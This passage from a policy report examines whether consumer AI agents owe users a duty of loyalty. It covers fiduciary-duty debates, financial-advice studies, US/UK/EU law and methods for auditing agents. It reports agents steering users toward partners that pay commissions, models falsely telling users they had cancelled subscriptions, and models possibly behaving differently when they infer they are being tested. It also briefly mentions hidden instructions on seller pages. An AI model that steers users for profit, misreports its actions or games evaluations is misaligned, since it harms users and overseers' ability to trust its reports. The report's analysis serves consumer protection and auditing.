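Some critics would say that software can't owe anyone loyalty because, unlike a human agent, it can't agree to work for a client, face penalties for betraying her, or pay damages. These are good reasons to impose the duty on the companies involved instead, since they can all make agreements and pay damages. It may be harder to divide responsibility between two companies. Rocket Money probably can't inspect how Anthropic trained its model, and Anthropic may not know all of Rocket Money's settings. Each could be liable for what it controls,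 though a user might struggle to show which of them caused her loss.

In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection to a similar duty for online platforms such as Facebook. They argued that directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and can't easily serve users as well if the company makes its money at users' expense. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. Laws on wages and safety also limit how a company may earn a profit. The two duties can therefore coexist, but the objection is still a good reason to expect resistance, because a provider that depends on commissions would have to find another source of income and would gain from interpreting the duty as narrowly as possible.

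The duty might also be too vague. It isn't clear, for example, whether a loss of £30 on a £480 policy "materially" undermines a user's interests. The loss is small for one user, but it comes to £30 million across a million users. AI companies could also argue that they don't understand their models well enough to guarantee loyalty. Owens and Law answer that if a company can't ensure its agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release them. This answer goes too far if it requires that a model never favour a partner by accident. Erickson's version of the duty would allow honest mistakes. A company can also decide whether to take commissions and which suppliers to search, even if it can't explain everything its model does.

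Some cases would be easy to judge. Owens and Law note that an American estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller of a house, because one wants a low price and the other a high one. An AI agent's provider would have much the same problem if it promised to find an insurer's customers a better deal while the insurer paid it to keep them from switching.

The duty would also cost money, and some free services might disappear. Providers could still show labelled ads next to an agent's work, but those that rely on commissions might have to charge users a fee. A user who loses £30 a year to steering gains nothing if a loyal agent costs £30 a year. Companies would have to pay for lawyers, records and training, which might drive small providers out of the market. American financial advisers have had the same dispute for years, and economists have measured some of the effects.

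### Did fiduciary duties improve human advice?

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) studies deferred annuities, retirement products that grow for years before they pay out. Two kinds of adviser sell them. Broker-dealers owe their clients a fiduciary duty in some states but not others, depending on state court rulings. Advisers who are also registered as investment advisers owe a federal fiduciary duty everywhere.

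The economists had data on every deferred annuity that one large company sold from 2013 to 2015. They compared 22,472 sales in counties along the borders between states with different rules, where people on either side should be similar. To allow for other differences between the states, they used the advisers with both registrations as a control group:

effect = (B₁ − B₀) − (D₁ − D₀)

Here B is the average annual return on annuities sold by broker-dealers, and D is the return on those sold by advisers with both registrations. The subscript is 1 in states where broker-dealers owe the duty and 0 elsewhere. After adjusting for risk, B was 0.20 percentage points higher in states with the duty, and D was 0.06 points lower. After rounding, the effect is 0.25 points, or about $300 a year on the broker-dealers' average sale of $119,400. The estimate is imprecise, and its plausible range is about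 0.03 to 0.47 points.

The duty also reduced the number of broker-dealer firms by 16%. The average county had about three, so roughly one firm was lost for every two counties. In an earlier draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020) found no fall in the number of annuities sold or the total amount invested, which suggests that most people could still find an adviser.

In the economists' model, nearly all of the improvement in advice came from the duty making poor advice less profitable. Higher fixed costs explain only 2% of the improvement, though they explain most of the fall in the number of firms. The economists also found that the best advice on the market got better, which would not have happened if average returns had risen only because compliance costs drove out the worst firms. Just closing those firms would have done less, because the remaining firms would have had little reason to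 change.

Using simulations, Bhattacharya and colleagues report in their 2025 published version that stricter duties would improve advice further. But in the working paper, a duty three times as strict also reduced a broker-dealer firm's chance of entering a market by about 0.8 percentage points, from 9%.

A fiduciary duty doesn't guarantee better advice. In states where broker-dealers owed no such duty, the annuities they sold had risk-adjusted returns 0.19 points higher than those sold by dually registered advisers, who did owe one. The two groups may work for different kinds of firm and attract different clients, so comparing them directly would be misleading.

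*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examined a federal attempt to extend the duty to brokers. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities. The study found that sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds, were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the Department of Labor proposed a rule in 2016 that would hold brokers to a fiduciary standard, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. A court struck down the rule in 2018, so some of the fall was probably a response to the prospect of a duty that no one had yet enforced.

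These studies are encouraging for agents that invest, since the products and the conflicts are similar. They are less informative about subscriptions and shopping, where each loss is much smaller. Clients enforce an adviser's duty through complaints, arbitration and lawsuits. Someone with a $119,400 annuity has a lot to gain from these, but a user whose agent overpaid by £30 has little to gain, even if she finds out. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits alone wouldn't be enough. But a regulator might find agents easier to police than human advisers, because a single disloyal setting can affect every user and may leave a record in the provider's system.

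## What the law requires now

No statute in the United States, Britain or the European Union imposes a general duty of loyalty on the providers of consumer agents. Providers must still obey older laws on sellers, advisers and insurers, and legislators in Washington and Brussels have proposed rules specifically for agents.

In one version of the home insurance example, the woman's agent lets her £620 policy renew although a rival charges £480. In another, it moves her to the partner's £510 policy and the provider collects its £60. The renewal costs her £110 more than the move to the partner, but the move is usually easier to challenge under these laws.

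### The United States

American states do most insurance regulation, so a broadband contract with the same prices in dollars is a simpler example for federal law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects her choice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

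If a provider advertises that its agent finds the lowest price, and the agent chooses the partner's offer over the $480 one, the advertisement is deceptive. If the provider promises only to save people money, it has kept its promise, because the bill fell by $110. The FTC could still argue that hiding the commission misled the user, or that the practice was unfair. A $30 loss is small, but the FTC counts small losses to many people as substantial injury, and the user can't avoid a loss she can't see. The provider would probably reply that the commission pays for a free service.

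The renewal is harder to challenge. The broadband company charged the woman, and she could have compared prices herself, so the agent's provider can argue that it didn't cause the loss and that she could have avoided it. The FTC would have a better case if the provider had advertised an agent that watches her bills but had quietly set it to ignore any saving below $150.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the ban on deception applies to recommendations. Someone who recommends a product must disclose a payment from the seller if the audience wouldn't expect it. An agent that writes "I recommend this supplier" comes close to making an endorsement as the guides describe it, but one that signs the user up with the supplier without comment hasn't obviously endorsed anything, even though it has influenced the outcome more.

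The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, passed in 2010, covers subscriptions sold online. The seller must state the terms clearly, get the customer's express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges. In 2024 the FTC adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis.

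In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle the FTC's claims under the 2010 law that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. The law binds the company that sells the subscription, so it applies to Rocket Money when it charges $15 a month for Rowan, but not when Rowan lets another company's subscription renew.

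Financial advisers have stricter obligations. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser must serve the client's best interest, which can include monitoring the account for as long as the two have agreed. The adviser may keep a conflict of interest if it fully discloses it and the client gives informed consent. The SEC used this law in the cases about Schwab's robo-adviser and the low-interest cash sweeps, so the law can apply to money that an adviser leaves in a poor default. The pension law of 1974 is stricter about commissions. Unless an exemption applies, someone who manages a workplace retirement plan may not accept money from a third party in connection with the plan's transactions, even if the manager discloses it.

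A broker such as Robinhood must act in a customer's best interest when it recommends an investment, but usually doesn't have to monitor her account afterwards. The SEC wrote this rule in 2019, before brokers offered AI agents that trade for customers. If a customer tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock, nobody has recommended anything. If she asks for a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers, the agent picks the companies, so it is harder to argue that the broker merely carried out an order.

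### A bill for agents in Congress

Senator Mark Warner wants Congress to regulate agents directly. He told the Treasury in June 2026 that agents, especially in finance, should owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for, as other fiduciaries do, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). On June 29 he released a discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). He introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending before the Senate's commerce committee. It isn't law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

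Under the June draft, an agent may not handle the user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her foreseeable harm, or goes against her instructions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person, and it may not use her data for advertising or profiling. No contract or consent can waive these duties, so a provider couldn't escape them by disclosing its commission in the terms of service.

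The draft would probably prohibit the move to the partner. One clause forbids a benefit to the software, which the draft calls a "custodial user agent", but the $60 commission goes to the provider. A court might well read that clause to include the provider, because software can't benefit from a commission. The clause on foreseeable harm could also cover the $30 loss.

The duty of care matters most for the renewal. The other clauses restrict how an agent accesses or manages the user's affairs, and a provider could argue that an agent that did nothing did neither. But a prudent person whose job was to keep someone's bills down would check the market before a contract renewed.

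The duties apply only to agents that users authorise to deal with large online platforms, meaning services with more than 50 million American customers. They would cover an agent that cancels a Meta subscription, but not one that only compares small insurers.

The draft also leaves some doubt about which companies would be responsible. It defines the provider as whoever operates or offers the agent, which in Rowan's case fits Rocket Money better than Anthropic. But it bars an agent from passing on its authority to an AI system that another company operates, unless the user specifically agrees and that system is bound by the same duties. If using a laboratory's model counts as passing on authority, the laboratory's system would have to meet those duties too.

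Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove those that break the rules. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so one default that worked against a million users could count as a million violations. In return, large platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms. Amazon, for example, could no longer simply refuse Meta's Muse. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's shopping assistant does.

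### The United Kingdom

British consumer law already applies to AI agents, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces much of it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells companies that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. A budgeting firm therefore can't excuse a biased agent by blaming the company that trained the model. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and make it compensate customers.

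The CMA gives the example of a service whose agent finds customers the cheapest deals that match their preferences. The service should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. A provider that didn't disclose the £60 commission or the omission of the £480 insurer would fall short on at least two of these. If it disclosed both, the example wouldn't clearly rule out the agent choosing the £510 policy, unless the provider had promised the cheapest.

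The CMA's accompanying research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), is firmer on steering, saying that an agent is likely to be unlawful if it steers people in ways that harm their economic interests. For a hypothetical agent that monitors subscriptions and looks for better deals on insurance and broadband, the paper lists legal risks including hidden incentives, limited searches and mistaken switches. It doesn't list failure to switch, although hidden incentives and limited searches could both cause it.

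Competition law may also apply to large companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a dominant company could be abusing its position if its agents favour its own services. That would cover a few companies, but not a small provider's deal with an insurer.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains new rules requiring subscription sellers to remind customers before a free trial ends or a contract renews, let them cancel easily, and give them another chance to withdraw after certain renewals. The government planned to start these rules in spring 2026 but postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest. They would help someone who has forgotten a film subscription, but not someone whose home insurance renews, because the Act excludes financial services.

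A reminder may also fail to reach her if an agent manages her inbox. Suppose she has told it never to bother her about renewals. The seller sends the email on time, the agent files it, and the subscription continues. The seller has complied with the rules, but she hasn't seen the warning meant to protect her.

For insurance, the more important rules come from the financial regulator, the FCA. Its ban on charging renewing customers more than new ones doesn't help the woman if her insurer would also charge a new customer £620. Since July 2023 the FCA has also applied the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

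The FCA says that a firm can cause foreseeable harm by failing to act as well as by acting, so the Consumer Duty is unusually relevant to an agent that lets the policy renew. A provider that offered to manage customers' insurance, and knew that its settings kept many of them on expensive policies, would have trouble showing that it had tried to deliver good outcomes. It would also have trouble defending a ranking that put its own £60 ahead of the customer's £30.

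The Duty binds only firms the FCA regulates. A company that arranges insurance for a commission generally needs the FCA's permission, but one that only sends a reminder may not. Customers can't sue under the Duty itself, but if they find out they have lost money, they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

### The European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that mislead or pressure consumers into decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, including decisions not to act. A provider that falsely told the woman that £620 was the best price would break the law even if she only left her policy alone. It is less clear whether someone who never thought about the renewal has made a decision.

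The directive also bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking. Busch thinks European rules requiring companies to explain their rankings probably extend to recommendations by agents, because legislators wrote them without reference to a particular technology. If so, the provider would have to disclose that commission affected the choice of partner. These rules are harder to apply to an agent that acts on a standing instruction, because the user neither types a search nor sees a list of results.

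A separate directive requires anyone who distributes insurance to act in their customers' best interests, and forbids pay arrangements that conflict with this duty. If an agent's provider counts as a distributor, the £60 commission is already a legal problem. Busch points out that it is unclear how terms such as "insurance intermediary" apply to transactions by agents, so this protection depends on a definition written before such agents existed.

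The Digital Markets Act restricts self-preferencing by gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission has designated because many businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own products above similar ones from other companies, and requires fair conditions for the ranking. This rule could matter for an agent built into a marketplace that sells its own goods. It does little about the partner's insurance, which isn't the provider's own product, and nothing about providers that aren't gatekeepers.

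Busch argues more broadly that consumer law presumes a human buyer. European law requires online shops to label the order button so that the customer explicitly acknowledges that she must pay. When an agent buys through a direct connection between two computer systems, there is no button, and it isn't clear whether the agent's acknowledgement counts as the customer's. Humans also need short, prominent notices, while an agent can read a long one and pick out what matters to the customer. Rules on manipulative design protect people from false countdown timers, but no rule specifically protects an agent from hidden instructions on a seller's page.

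He thinks the aims of the old rules, such as informed consent, still make sense, so he would clarify how the rules apply to agents rather than replace them, and later build some of them into the technical standards that agents use. For example, a shop might have to give agents an equivalent of the button that consumers use to withdraw from a contract. He also suggests duties of "loyalty by design" for providers with conflicts of interest, and stronger rules where no human confirms the purchase.

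That programme seems sensible for purchases and has the advantage of keeping rules that courts already understand. It offers less to a user whose contract renews without a new transaction. His most useful idea for her is that the law should pay more attention to how an agent is set up, because that is when she or the provider decides what will happen later. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members of the publishing organisation that supported or contributed to the series, though he alone is responsible for the paper's views.

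### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that takes up part of this argument. It would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

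Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A similarly worded rule already applies to online platforms, but Article 10 would cover every business with an online interface. In the most serious cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

This would help against an agent that asks three questions before switching to the rival and none before switching to the partner. It would be harder to use against an agent that never searches the rival. The user doesn't see the list of insurers or the minimum saving, so there is no misleading screen to complain about.

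The proposal aims to remove obstacles to cancelling online contracts, and *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an "off switch" for subscriptions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text would also confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer's decision. That helps someone whom a seller tricks into staying, but it may do less for someone who is still paying for a service she has stopped using.

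The rules on agents are in Articles 26 and 27. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that they would cover software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention. That may include simple tools that follow fixed rules, so a service like Switchcraft could be covered as well as one built on a language model. An agent would still be covered if the user approved every purchase.

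When someone first used such an agent, she would have to choose one of three levels of autonomy:

- The agent asks her to confirm every contract.
- It asks only about the kinds of contract she specifies, for example those above a certain price.
- It concludes contracts without asking.

The provider would have to confirm the consumer's choice in a lasting form and let her change it at any time. The provider would therefore no longer choose one important default. An agent that concludes contracts for consumers in the EU could not use either of Robinhood's approval defaults, which are on for its trading agents and off for its card.

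But all three levels concern contracts that the agent is about to make. Like the consent rule in the Stanford proposal, the choice therefore protects a user from unwanted purchases much better than from unwanted renewals.

To address the partner's commission, the proposal includes a duty to inform, which Dolejš says is meant to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". The woman would at least learn that her agent's provider has other interests, but she may still not get the £480 policy, given the experiments in which disclosure left people no better off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes the related criticism that the whole proposal leaves too much work to users. She advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wants stricter rules.

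### Inaction and proof

Most of these laws regulate something a company does, such as making a claim, ranking offers or designing a screen. An agent that lets a contract renew may do none of these. The laws that deal best with inaction, such as the FCA's Consumer Duty and the American duties on investment advisers, apply to firms that have agreed to look after someone's money. They cover investments and some insurance, but not broadband contracts or film subscriptions.

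Outside finance, a provider's liability for inaction depends heavily on what it promised. A company that advertises constant monitoring takes on more legal risk than one that offers to "help with your bills", even if their agents behave identically. This gives providers a reason to promise less. A regulator may also learn more about a provider's legal position from its advertising than from its code.

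The law is also unclear about who pays for an honest mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets one that costs much more than she expected. The American bill wouldn't settle whether she, the hotel or the provider bears the loss. Busch finds little guidance in European consumer law either. A provider accused of steering can exploit this uncertainty by describing a biased choice as an error.

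To prove steering, the woman would have to show that the £480 offer existed, that her agent could have reached it, and that the provider's interests influenced the choice. The provider holds nearly all the evidence for the last two points. European courts can require a trader to prove the factual claims in its advertising, but that helps little when the provider has made no claim.

Records would make this easier, and both the American draft and the CMA's research mention them. The draft would require agents to record their actions in real time and show users the records on request. For the move to the partner, such a record might include the search and the offers it returned, but for the renewal it could be blank. So the law would also have to require agents to record decisions not to act, including the offers they rejected and the setting that ruled them out.

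Regulators can demand internal documents, which makes them much better placed than users to prove a case. They don't always have to show that the provider meant to do harm, since a practice can be unfair or deceptive under American law without that intent. But they still need to show how the practice harmed people. A minimum saving of £150 looks reasonable, and its effect shows only when someone compares what the agent did with what it would have done at £100.

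## How to test whether an agent is loyal

An audit is a test of an agent's choices by someone other than the team that built it. Loyal agents also make bad choices, so an auditor looking for steering has to show that a choice depends on what the provider gains. If the woman's agent would have bought the partner's £510 policy instead of the £480 one even without the £60 commission, it may be bad at choosing policies, but the commission didn't cause her loss.

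### Changing only who pays

The basic method is a matched comparison. The auditor runs two sets of trials with the same users, instructions and offers, and changes only the commission paid to the agent's provider. In one set a partner company pays the provider £60 for each new customer, and in the other nobody pays. If the agent picks the partner 70% of the time in the first set and 50% in the second, either the commission or chance explains the difference.

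*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' loyalty in online marketplaces. Each of its 52 shopping tasks has two versions with the same request, catalogue and prices, but the marketplace promotes certain products in only one of them, for example with sponsored slots. The researchers picked the promoted products at random from those that weren't best for the user. Agents bought the best product in 78.6% of trials without the promotion and 17.3% with it. Because they could usually do the task without the promotion, incompetence can't explain the drop.

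That test measures how susceptible the agent is to a shop's interests. To test loyalty, the auditor has to change the provider's interests instead. This is easiest if the provider lends her a copy of the agent and its table of commissions. Otherwise, she can compare the agent's choices before and after a supplier joins the provider's partner scheme, but the supplier may have changed other things at the same time.

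A matched comparison can also miss a disloyal agent. If training has taught the model to prefer the partner's name, removing the £60 for a test won't change its choice. The auditor can check for this by swapping the names, so the partner appears to offer the £480 policy and the rival the £510 one. An agent that chooses on price alone will now pick the partner. If the agent picks the partner both before and after the swap, it is following the name, though it may have learned that preference from the partner's good reputation. ABxLab, the page-altering system of Cherep and colleagues, works on existing websites, so an auditor could swap names there without building a shop.

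### How many trials it takes

Agents don't always make the same choice twice, so the auditor needs enough trials to rule out chance. A standard formula for comparing two proportions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of trials in each arm (with and without the commission), and p₁ and p₂ are the corresponding shares of trials in which the agent picks the partner. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the commission has no effect (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size (80% power).

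To tell 50% from 55%, a tester needs 7.84 × 0.4975/0.0025, or about 1,560 trials per arm, but only about 90 to tell 50% from 70%. The smaller effect can still be worth finding. If a commission moves 5% of a million users to a policy that costs £30 more, those users lose £1.5 million in total.

Maier and colleagues ran 100 trials per model in each experiment, which is enough to detect large effects. But comparing two groups of 100 trials would miss a change from 50% to 55% about nine times in ten.

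The formula assumes the trials are independent. Running one insurance case 1,560 times shows little beyond how the agent handles that case, so the auditor needs cases from many different users and markets. Using the same cases in both arms helps because differences between the cases largely cancel out. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) runs each of 192 booking situations once as a control and again in nine variants, most of which change a single thing the agent sees. An auditor who tests 20 loyal agents at 5% significance should expect one false alarm, so she should repeat any suspicious result before publishing it.

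### The user's loss

A second measure shows how much the choice costs the user:

user's loss = value of the best available option − value of the chosen option

If the policies offer the same cover, the woman's loss is the difference in price, which is £30 with the partner and £140 with a renewal.

The auditor can average this loss within each arm. Suppose the agent always picks either the partner, which loses the user £30, or the cheapest rival, which loses the user nothing. If it picks the partner 50% of the time without a commission and 70% with one, the average loss is £15 without the commission and £21 with it. The commission therefore costs the user £6 on average, and the remaining £15 has some other cause.

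A loss to the user doesn't by itself prove that an agent is disloyal, since the cause may be a vague request. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on Wadi and Ma's test of eight models in a simulated shop. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instruction was vague and looking at product details carried an artificial cost.

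It can also be hard to say which option is best. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by designing each task so that only one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference the user states. An auditor can do the same by comparing policies with identical cover from equally reliable insurers. But she then learns nothing about how the agent handles harder choices, such as whether to avoid a cheap insurer that underpays claims. To test those, she would need to ask users beforehand how much reliability is worth to them.

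Averages can hide losses too. In one of Liu's variants, the booking site preselected an optional extra. When users didn't want the extra, the agents bought it in 11.3% of bookings, compared with none in the control. When users did want it, the agents left it out of 22% of bookings, compared with 40% in the control. These effects cancelled out in the overall success rate, so an auditor looking only at that rate would have missed both.

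### Contracts the agent leaves alone

To catch renewals that the agent should have prevented, the auditor has to start from a list of the user's contracts and search the market independently of the agent. If the auditor finds a £480 offer on the day the user's policy renews at £620, she records a £140 loss, even if the agent's log is empty. The search should use the user's own details and count only offers the user could have accepted.

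Next, the auditor must test whether the inaction depends on the provider's gain. In a simulated market, she can vary whether the current insurer pays the provider for customers who stay. She should also vary the agent's default settings, because an agent set to switch only for savings of at least £150 would renew the same policy whether or not the insurer pays. In the real market, she can compare losses on contracts whose suppliers pay the provider with losses on other contracts. A gap would be a good reason to investigate, but not proof, since the suppliers may differ in other ways.

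The auditor can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Liu had 17 open-weight models try to cancel subscriptions on a simulated site that put obstacles in the way. The models failed in 440 cases, and in 184 of those they told the user they had succeeded. The smallest model produced 108 of these false reports, so the rate is weak evidence about agents on sale. The auditor should still check whether the subscription has ended and whether the next payment leaves the user's account.

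An agent could avoid most losses by asking the user about everything, but that would defeat the purpose of having one. Liu therefore counts unnecessary questions separately. A simple program that asked before every step made no mistakes but asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per task, while another made no mistakes and asked no unnecessary questions.

### What can spoil a test

For seven years, Volkswagen evaded American emissions standards with cars that ran more cleanly when they detected a test. A language model might behave differently under test without anyone programming it to. In *Test AI, Against What?*, Hand warns that researchers have documented this in models that infer they are being evaluated. Hand works for Consumer Reports, an American organisation that pays ordinary prices for the products it tests. It tests financial apps similarly, by opening accounts, putting money in them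 and making small transactions without telling the company which accounts are its own.

Detecting a five-point difference would require buying 3,120 insurance policies, which is impractical. A compromise is to run most of the trials in a simulated market and use a smaller number of secret accounts to check that the agent behaves the same way in the real market. With about 90 accounts per arm, this check would detect only large differences.

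An update can make a test result out of date, as happened in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. Maier and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o changed between the original flight study and their replication. An auditor should therefore record the date, version and settings, and repeat the test after an update.

Personalized prices can make a loyal agent look as if it is steering users. If sellers quote two test accounts different prices, the agent may have good reason to choose differently for each. The auditor can give the accounts similar histories, assign them randomly to the two arms of the test, and run both arms at the same time. She should also save the offers each account received and measure that account's loss against them.

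Many researchers use one model to judge another, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes plans to do this for agent ratings. Model judges can disagree widely, as they did in the replication of the flight study. Li et al. and Liu avoid this by using a program to compare each result with a known correct answer, which works for prices, sellers and renewal dates. A model judge is more useful for assessing tone, such as whether the agent disparaged a rival, and people should check a random sample of its verdicts.

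The most serious obstacle may be limited access to information. Without commission data, an outsider can show that an agent favours a company but not that the agent's provider gains. Logs of what the agent viewed help to locate the source of the bias. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, the agent viewed it in all 60 trials, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. Most of the increase in purchases therefore came from how the agent treated the product after viewing it, which purchase data alone couldn't have shown.

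### Tests, documents and real accounts

A company's documents can reveal a conflict of interest before anyone loses money. Under *Principle 7* of Consumer Reports' standard for AI in finance, a company should keep an inventory of its conflicts and refuse payments that would bias the product toward a third party. It should also be able to show, from its development and fine-tuning records, that it judged the product mainly by consumers' financial results.

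Inspecting these records matters even if the agent passes every test. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that correcting a system's behaviour can leave the conflict of interest intact. A provider that still earns commissions could change the agent's settings after the audit.

But documents don't show how a model behaves. The table lists four ways to steer an agent and what an auditor could learn about each from a matched comparison and from documents.

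| How the provider steers | Matched comparison | Contracts, prompts and settings |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the system prompt favours partners | Visible if the sentence changes with the commissions | Visible |
| Training has taught the model to prefer a partner | Visible if the auditor also swaps names | Possibly nothing in writing |
| The search leaves out a rival | Visible only if the test includes the search | Visible in the list of suppliers |
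| The agent ignores savings below £150 | Visible only if the auditor varies the setting | The number is visible, but not its effect |

A third method is to report what happened in real accounts, including contracts the agent left alone. This is the best way to measure the total harm to users, and it works even if the auditor hasn't guessed how the provider steers. It is weaker evidence of what caused the harm, because users and suppliers differ in many ways. A provider that measured its users' savings only against the suppliers it searches could report no loss for someone who missed the £480 policy, so an independent auditor should choose the sample of accounts and run the market search.

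### Judging companies by their customers' results

Lauren Willis, a legal scholar who studied the American overdraft default, argues in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015) that companies adapt to rules on disclosure and product design faster than regulators can rewrite them. She wants regulators to set standards for outcomes instead and let companies decide how to meet them, much as an emissions limit lets a factory decide how to cut its pollution. For example, a bank might have to show that 80% of customers who pay a fee knew about it when they could still avoid it. If the share in a sample of its customers was lower, the bank might have to repay some of the fees.

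When people don't want to understand a product, Willis would test whether it suits them. This test fits agents better, because people use an agent partly to avoid learning about insurance. In one of her proposals, which applies almost directly to agents, regulators would measure how well customers choose with the best available decision aids and require companies to match that result. For agents, the independent market search could be the decision aid, and the standard could be a maximum average loss per contract. Willis also considers comparing each company with the median of its industry, but warns that a whole industry can do badly. For example, the median agent would pass even if every agent let expensive policies renew.

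Testing real customers has precedents. Willis (2019), in *Is time up for mandated disclosure?*, notes that before American drug companies can sell a medicine widely without a prescription, they must show in a trial of over-the-counter sales that actual buyers understand the directions.

Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, is more sceptical. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), he writes that we know surprisingly little about how such standards work in practice. Companies can cheat, or meet the letter of a standard and defeat its purpose. Regulators can also measure too little. An early American standard for medicine containers tested only whether children could open them. Many adults also struggled to open them, so they left them open, which put children at risk. Similarly, a standard that measured only price would reward agents for choosing insurers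 that underpay claims.

Willis expects evasion too. When regulators measured pollution at ground level, some factories built taller chimneys, and the regulators had to change the calculation. She also accepts that companies might turn away customers likely to do badly on a test. An agent's provider could similarly reject people whose homes are hard to insure. She replies that existing rules have the same weaknesses, and that regulators would learn something from the tests even if the standards failed. Her reply is a strong argument for measuring users' losses, but a weaker one for fining companies over a measure that nobody has yet tried to game.

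### Who audits agents in 2026

Consumer Reports has published the most developed standard, the Consumer Finance AI Standard. Its nine principles include loyalty and a "duty of vigor", which requires a product to actively advance the consumer's interest and tell her about rights and options she may not know she has. An agent that let an expensive policy renew without telling the consumer would have trouble meeting that duty. Consumer Reports has also published its test procedures so that laboratories, banks and regulators can use them, but it doesn't seem to have published a loyalty rating of any named consumer agent. If it does, it could end up rating its competitors, because it has its own AI adviser, AskCR. Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* describes AskCR as free from commercial influence.

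Official checks in American banking mostly don't test whether an agent is loyal. Hand points out that banks validate their own models, companies hire their own auditors and decide what those auditors examine, and government examiners announce their visits. Federal banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026, but it doesn't cover generative AI or agents.

Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned an open test that anyone can run. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) used it to test GPT-4o mini, which he had instructed to act as a fiduciary. A second model, acting as judge, passed GPT-4o mini in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. Only two scenarios tested a conflict of interest. GPT-4o mini passed both, but an agent that gave in to a commission half the time would also pass both a quarter of the time. Greenwood acknowledges that GPT-4o mini was a stand-in for a real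 product and that he hadn't measured how much the judge's verdicts vary.

Academic benchmarks are much larger, but they mostly test whether an agent sides with its user over someone other than the provider. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 10,298 test cases, including financial advice and shopping. Liu notes that the cases lack a matched version of each decision without the manipulation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests whether an agent protects its user's interests in a conversation with another party. Li and Shi wrote 25 of the 75 public cases after training their own models, so those models could not have learned those answers in advance.

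The flight experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to an audit for steering, because it varied the commission paid to the company running the assistant. But the researchers wrote the system prompts and tested models rather than finished products. Nobody outside the companies seems to have published a matched comparison of this kind for an agent that consumers can buy.

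## Design rules for agents that act on defaults

A provider could adopt most of the rules below voluntarily, or a regulator could require them. They cover the provider's income, the agent's settings and actions, and how a user leaves. Nobody seems to have tested them together, so the case for them rests mostly on evidence about people and older services.

### Commissions

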